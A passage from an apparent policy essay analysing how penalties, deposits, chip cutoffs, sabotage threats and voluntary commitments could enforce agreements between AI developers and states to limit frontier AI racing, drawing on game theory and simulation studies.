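The calculation changes if a breach brings a decisive advantage, because the rival can no longer respond. The company that breaches then gets T in every period. In a prisoner's dilemma T is always larger than R, so breaching is better than complying however patient the companies are.

Even a small chance of such an advantage can be enough. Suppose the rival notices after one period, so that cheating is normally worth 14 and complying is worth 30. Let w be the chance that the breach brings a decisive advantage before the rival notices, and V the value of that advantage. A company cheats when

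w > 16 / (V − 14)

If V is 50, the value of receiving T forever, the company needs a 44% chance of success. If V is 200, it needs 9%, and if V is 1,000, less than 2%. A government that expects to dominate the world could put V higher still, so it might cheat even if it thought success very unlikely.

James Fearon, who wrote the standard account of commitment problems, doubts that AI could free a state from punishment by a nuclear power. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). To destroy a rival's whole arsenal in one strike, a state would need an enormously complex plan that it could never test. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a state with a huge economic and military lead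 could not safely invade a nuclear rival.

Fearon's argument does more to limit V than to protect an agreement. Nobody would start a nuclear war over an undeclared training run, and a state could gain a great deal from AI without invading anyone. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks it is close to a decisive advantage will be as hard to deter as one that is right.

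Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a different reason for doubt. A state with very advanced AI might dominate rivals that have today's models, but not rivals only slightly behind it. Those rivals could steal its models or attack its data centres before it gained a large enough lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think an agreement would need very strong penalties, perhaps even for small violations, and they find few concrete proposals for such penalties.

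Companies are in a better position than states here. If Alder gained a lead that Birch could never close, Birch's threat to race would no longer deter Alder, but a court could still fine Alder and the government could still shut down its data centres. That protection would last until Alder's AI, or whoever controlled it, could resist the government too.

### Which penalties are available

Rivals can choose from six main penalties, which differ most in speed and in who bears the cost.

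| Penalty | Who can impose it | How fast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Regulator or court | Months or years | Often far smaller than the gain |
| Forfeited deposit | Whoever holds the money | Days after a confirmed breach | No larger than the parties will tie up |
| Loss of chips or cloud access | Governments and suppliers | Hours for cloud, months for chips | The developer keeps the chips it owns |
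| Trade sanctions | Governments | Often years to have their full effect | They also hurt the country that imposes them |
| Resumed racing | The rival | At once | It raises the risk for everyone |
| Sabotage | Mainly states | Hours to months | It may only cause delay, and could start a war |

A deposit is the best penalty for a modest breach, because the injured party doesn't have to sue and the parties can set the amount in advance.

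Cutting off a company's access to technology can do more damage than a fine. In April 2018 the US government banned American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE had stopped its main operations because it depended on American chips. The government lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the new terms.

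AI developers have a similar weakness because a few companies make most advanced chips and three American companies supply most of the world's cloud computing. But cutting off a developer that owns its chips would work too slowly to stop a breach that benefits it within weeks. If the developer and its rivals started with equal computing power, and theirs tripled every year while it could buy no more, it would have 58% as much as they did after six months and a third as much after a year.

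The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it has less left to threaten in response to a breach. It could relax the restrictions as part of an agreement and restore them after a breach, but China would keep the chips it had bought in the meantime. China also has leverage, as it showed in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which carmakers need for electric motors.

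Governments can also withhold access to customers. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Companies would join because governments would pay more for AI that met the standards and shut others out of valuable markets. The penalty would work best on companies that sell to governments and would do little to a military project that has no customers.

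### Deterrence by sabotage

States that cannot rely on courts or trade might threaten to attack a rival's AI project, as *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend this idea, known as MAIM, against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that overwhelmed everyone else, and that no rival would believe a promise not to use them. Rivals would therefore consider an attack even without a doctrine for it. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would do better to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, and to start with the mildest forms of attack.

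Frontier AI is also an easy target currently. It depends on data centres that are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, companies with weak security, and a fragile supply chain. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw one red line at fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation. They cite projections that this research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt the work.

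They see sabotage as a route to agreements rather than a substitute for them. Wary rivals would probably reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. The threat of an attack gives a reluctant state a reason to accept inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that stability requires each side to be able to both see and sabotage the other's projects.

The critics' strongest objections concern detection. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points to a circular argument. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections it cannot tell when to carry out the threat. AI research also becomes automated gradually, so a developer can approach the red line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

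AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a country could mistake a harmless project for a superintelligence project or miss a real one. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that it had trained cheaply. Closer spying would reduce such mistakes but, like close inspection, could reveal the rival's methods.

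The threat also has to be believable. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are easier to carry out, but a developer can restart a damaged training run from its last good copy. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI's analyst had never seen sabotage halt AI development in the tabletop exercises they took part in, where American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's projects.

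If an AI project loses three months of every year to sabotage, two years of work takes two years and eight months. A government that expects the project to let it dominate the world would probably accept that delay. To deter such a government, the attacker would have to threaten things other than the project, which makes a wider war more likely.

Even limited sabotage could lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide that American superintelligence was a smaller risk than nuclear war, and the United States might then dismiss their threat of sabotage as a bluff.

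Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that even failed sabotage forces a rival to spend money on protection, and that a rival that carries on regardless reveals its intentions. They also argue that a red line does not have to be precise. No one has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, even though the United States has never said exactly what would bring retaliation.

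The power grid is a poor comparison, because a country notices a blackout at once but may not know for months that a rival has automated its research. Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing about the dangers of racing, since a race without any shared understanding about sabotage could also end in an attack. But this shows only that MAIM may be better than an unregulated race, not that it is better than other ways of slowing one.

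Two alternatives rely on resilience. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each protects its own and keeps up with the other. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes strengthening the AI industry against attack and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow AI down. Both are based on the view that a country able to survive a rival's progress has less reason to strike first. But some of Mazarr's measures, such as hiding and dispersing data centres, would make an agreement to limit AI much harder to verify.

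Sabotage looks more useful as a backup to an agreement than as a replacement for one. An agreement can define a breach and supply inspectors' evidence, which partly answers the objection about detection. It can also limit chips and data centres, the earlier and more visible red lines that MIRI recommends. The attacker then has only a small lead to cancel, so a delay is more useful. If six months of secret racing had put a rival three months ahead, three months of disruption would bring the two level again. The risk of escalation would remain, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the threat to weaken as better algorithms reduce the need for large data centres. Companies cannot lawfully use sabotage to penalise a breach.

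### Voluntary commitments in a simulated race

Nobody has tried most of these penalties on frontier developers, so the closest thing to a test is a simulation. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies penalties and rewards in a model of a technology race. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds agreements that the racers can sign.

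Two developers race for W rounds on average. In each round, a developer can take precautions at a cost of c, or skip them and move s times as fast. The two share an income of b per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize, B, which they split if they tie. A developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

The 2021 paper sets b at 4, c at 1, s at 1.5, W at 100 and B at 10,000. With a 50% chance of disaster, a developer's average payoff per round is:

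| | Careful rival | Careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 51 | 0.6 |
| Careless developer | 76.2 | 38.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/s, or 33%, the two developers earn more when both are careless. If it is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, careful behaviour spreads on its own. Penalties are therefore needed only when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%.

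The simulation has 100 developers, who tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something at random. Han and colleagues first tested a strategy of starting carefully and then copying the rival's last move. This strategy sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it did not improve safety here. A careless developer can take the whole prize from a careful one, and the prize is worth far more than the income along the way, so later punishment matters less, as it does when a developer gains a decisive advantage.

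In Han and colleagues' model, a penalty slows a careless rival but also slows the developer that imposes it. Penalties made developers more careful at intermediate levels of risk. When penalties slowed the rival a lot and the developer imposing them only a little, they also discouraged fast development at low levels of risk, where both developers would have gained from it. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

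The 2021 model avoids the problem by punishing only developers that sign an agreement and break it. A developer can decline to sign and be as careless as it likes, or it can sign and then either comply or cheat. Some developers that comply also accept a loss to punish those that cheat, and these punishers are careless themselves when the other side has not signed.

At low risk, careless developers that stayed out of the agreement dominated. In the lower part of the middle range, signers that punished cheats dominated, and at higher risks most developers were careful without signing. Han and colleagues found similar results when an outside institution punished the cheats. Voluntary agreements therefore increased safety where it was needed without slowing developers down elsewhere.

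The result depends on strong penalties. In one version, punishing a cheat reduces the cheat's speed by 1 and the honest developer's by 0.3. The cheat slows from 1.5 to 0.5 and the honest developer from 1 to 0.7, so the honest developer wins the race. If punishing also slows the honest developer by 1, that developer stops completely while the cheat continues at 0.5. In that version, some developers kept signing agreements and breaking them.

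The model has serious limits as evidence about real companies. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and their directors do not copy one another at random. A disaster in the model ruins only the careless developer, while a real one could harm its rivals and the public, so "over-regulation" in the model might be sensible caution in reality. The model also assumes that signers detect every breach by the next round. It supports the narrower conclusion that a voluntary agreement can work if signers notice cheats quickly, can slow them down with little loss to themselves, and do not hold back against rivals that refuse to sign.

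### Leaving, renegotiating and joining late

Few parties will sign an agreement they can never leave, but if leaving is easy, a party can quit just as the limits begin to matter. The main protection is a notice period. If Alder must give 90 days' notice, and the limits and inspections continue throughout, it cannot get ahead by leaving suddenly, because Birch can prepare to start racing on the same day Alder does. With the payoffs used earlier, racing from a level start is worth 10 to Alder and staying is worth 30, so Alder has no reason to leave unless it has come to expect an easy win. The notice period should therefore last longer than Birch needs to respond, and the bank should hold Alder's deposit until inspectors have checked Alder's conduct up to the last day.

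Renegotiation can weaken a penalty that seemed strong. After a breach, both companies would get 3 per period by returning to the agreement and only 1 by racing. Alder can therefore cheat, apologise and expect Birch to forgive it. If Birch notices after one period and forgives at once, Alder gets 5 in that period and 27 over the remaining nine, for a total of 32 instead of the 30 it would have got by complying.

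The parties can solve this by agreeing in advance on what a party that cheats must pay to rejoin the agreement. If Alder had to pay Birch more than 2.2 to rejoin, cheating would no longer be worthwhile. Birch would accept, since it would rather have the payment and the agreement than a race. The deposit could serve as this payment, provided Alder had to replace it before the agreement resumed.

The agreement also needs regular reviews, because triggers go out of date. If a review ends without agreement, keeping the old terms in force gives the leader a reason to negotiate better ones. If the agreement expired instead, the leader could refuse every proposal and wait for the limits to lapse.

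A laboratory that never signed the agreement can catch up with the signatories without breaking any promise. Suppose a third laboratory, Cedar, did not sign and is seven months behind Alder and Birch, which twice a year wait 75 days before using a new model for research. If each new model would double the speed of their research, they lose about 75 days of progress a year by waiting, and Cedar catches up in a little under three years. If each new model would make their research five times as fast, Cedar catches up in less than two years.

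Cedar also makes cheating more tempting for the others. If it takes so many customers from the companies that hold back that R falls from 3 to 2.5, while T and P stay the same, the agreement can survive a detection delay of at most four periods instead of six.

In the simulated race, signers were careless towards outsiders. Alder can't do this in practice because it can develop AI at only one speed, so if it races against Cedar, it also races against Birch. Han and colleagues leave agreements among more than two developers to future work.

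The agreement could let Alder and Birch resume development if an outsider came within three months of them. This would protect them from Cedar, but Cedar's progress could end the agreement even though both signatories had complied. Alder might even help Cedar catch up, by investing in it or licensing a model to it, so the agreement would have to treat research that a signatory pays for elsewhere as the signatory's own.

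Bringing Cedar in early would be safer. A newcomer needs a lot of computing power well before it has a dangerous model, so a government could require cloud companies and chip suppliers to refuse large developers that don't accept the same limits. Cedar would then have to decide whether to sign while it still needed the chips.
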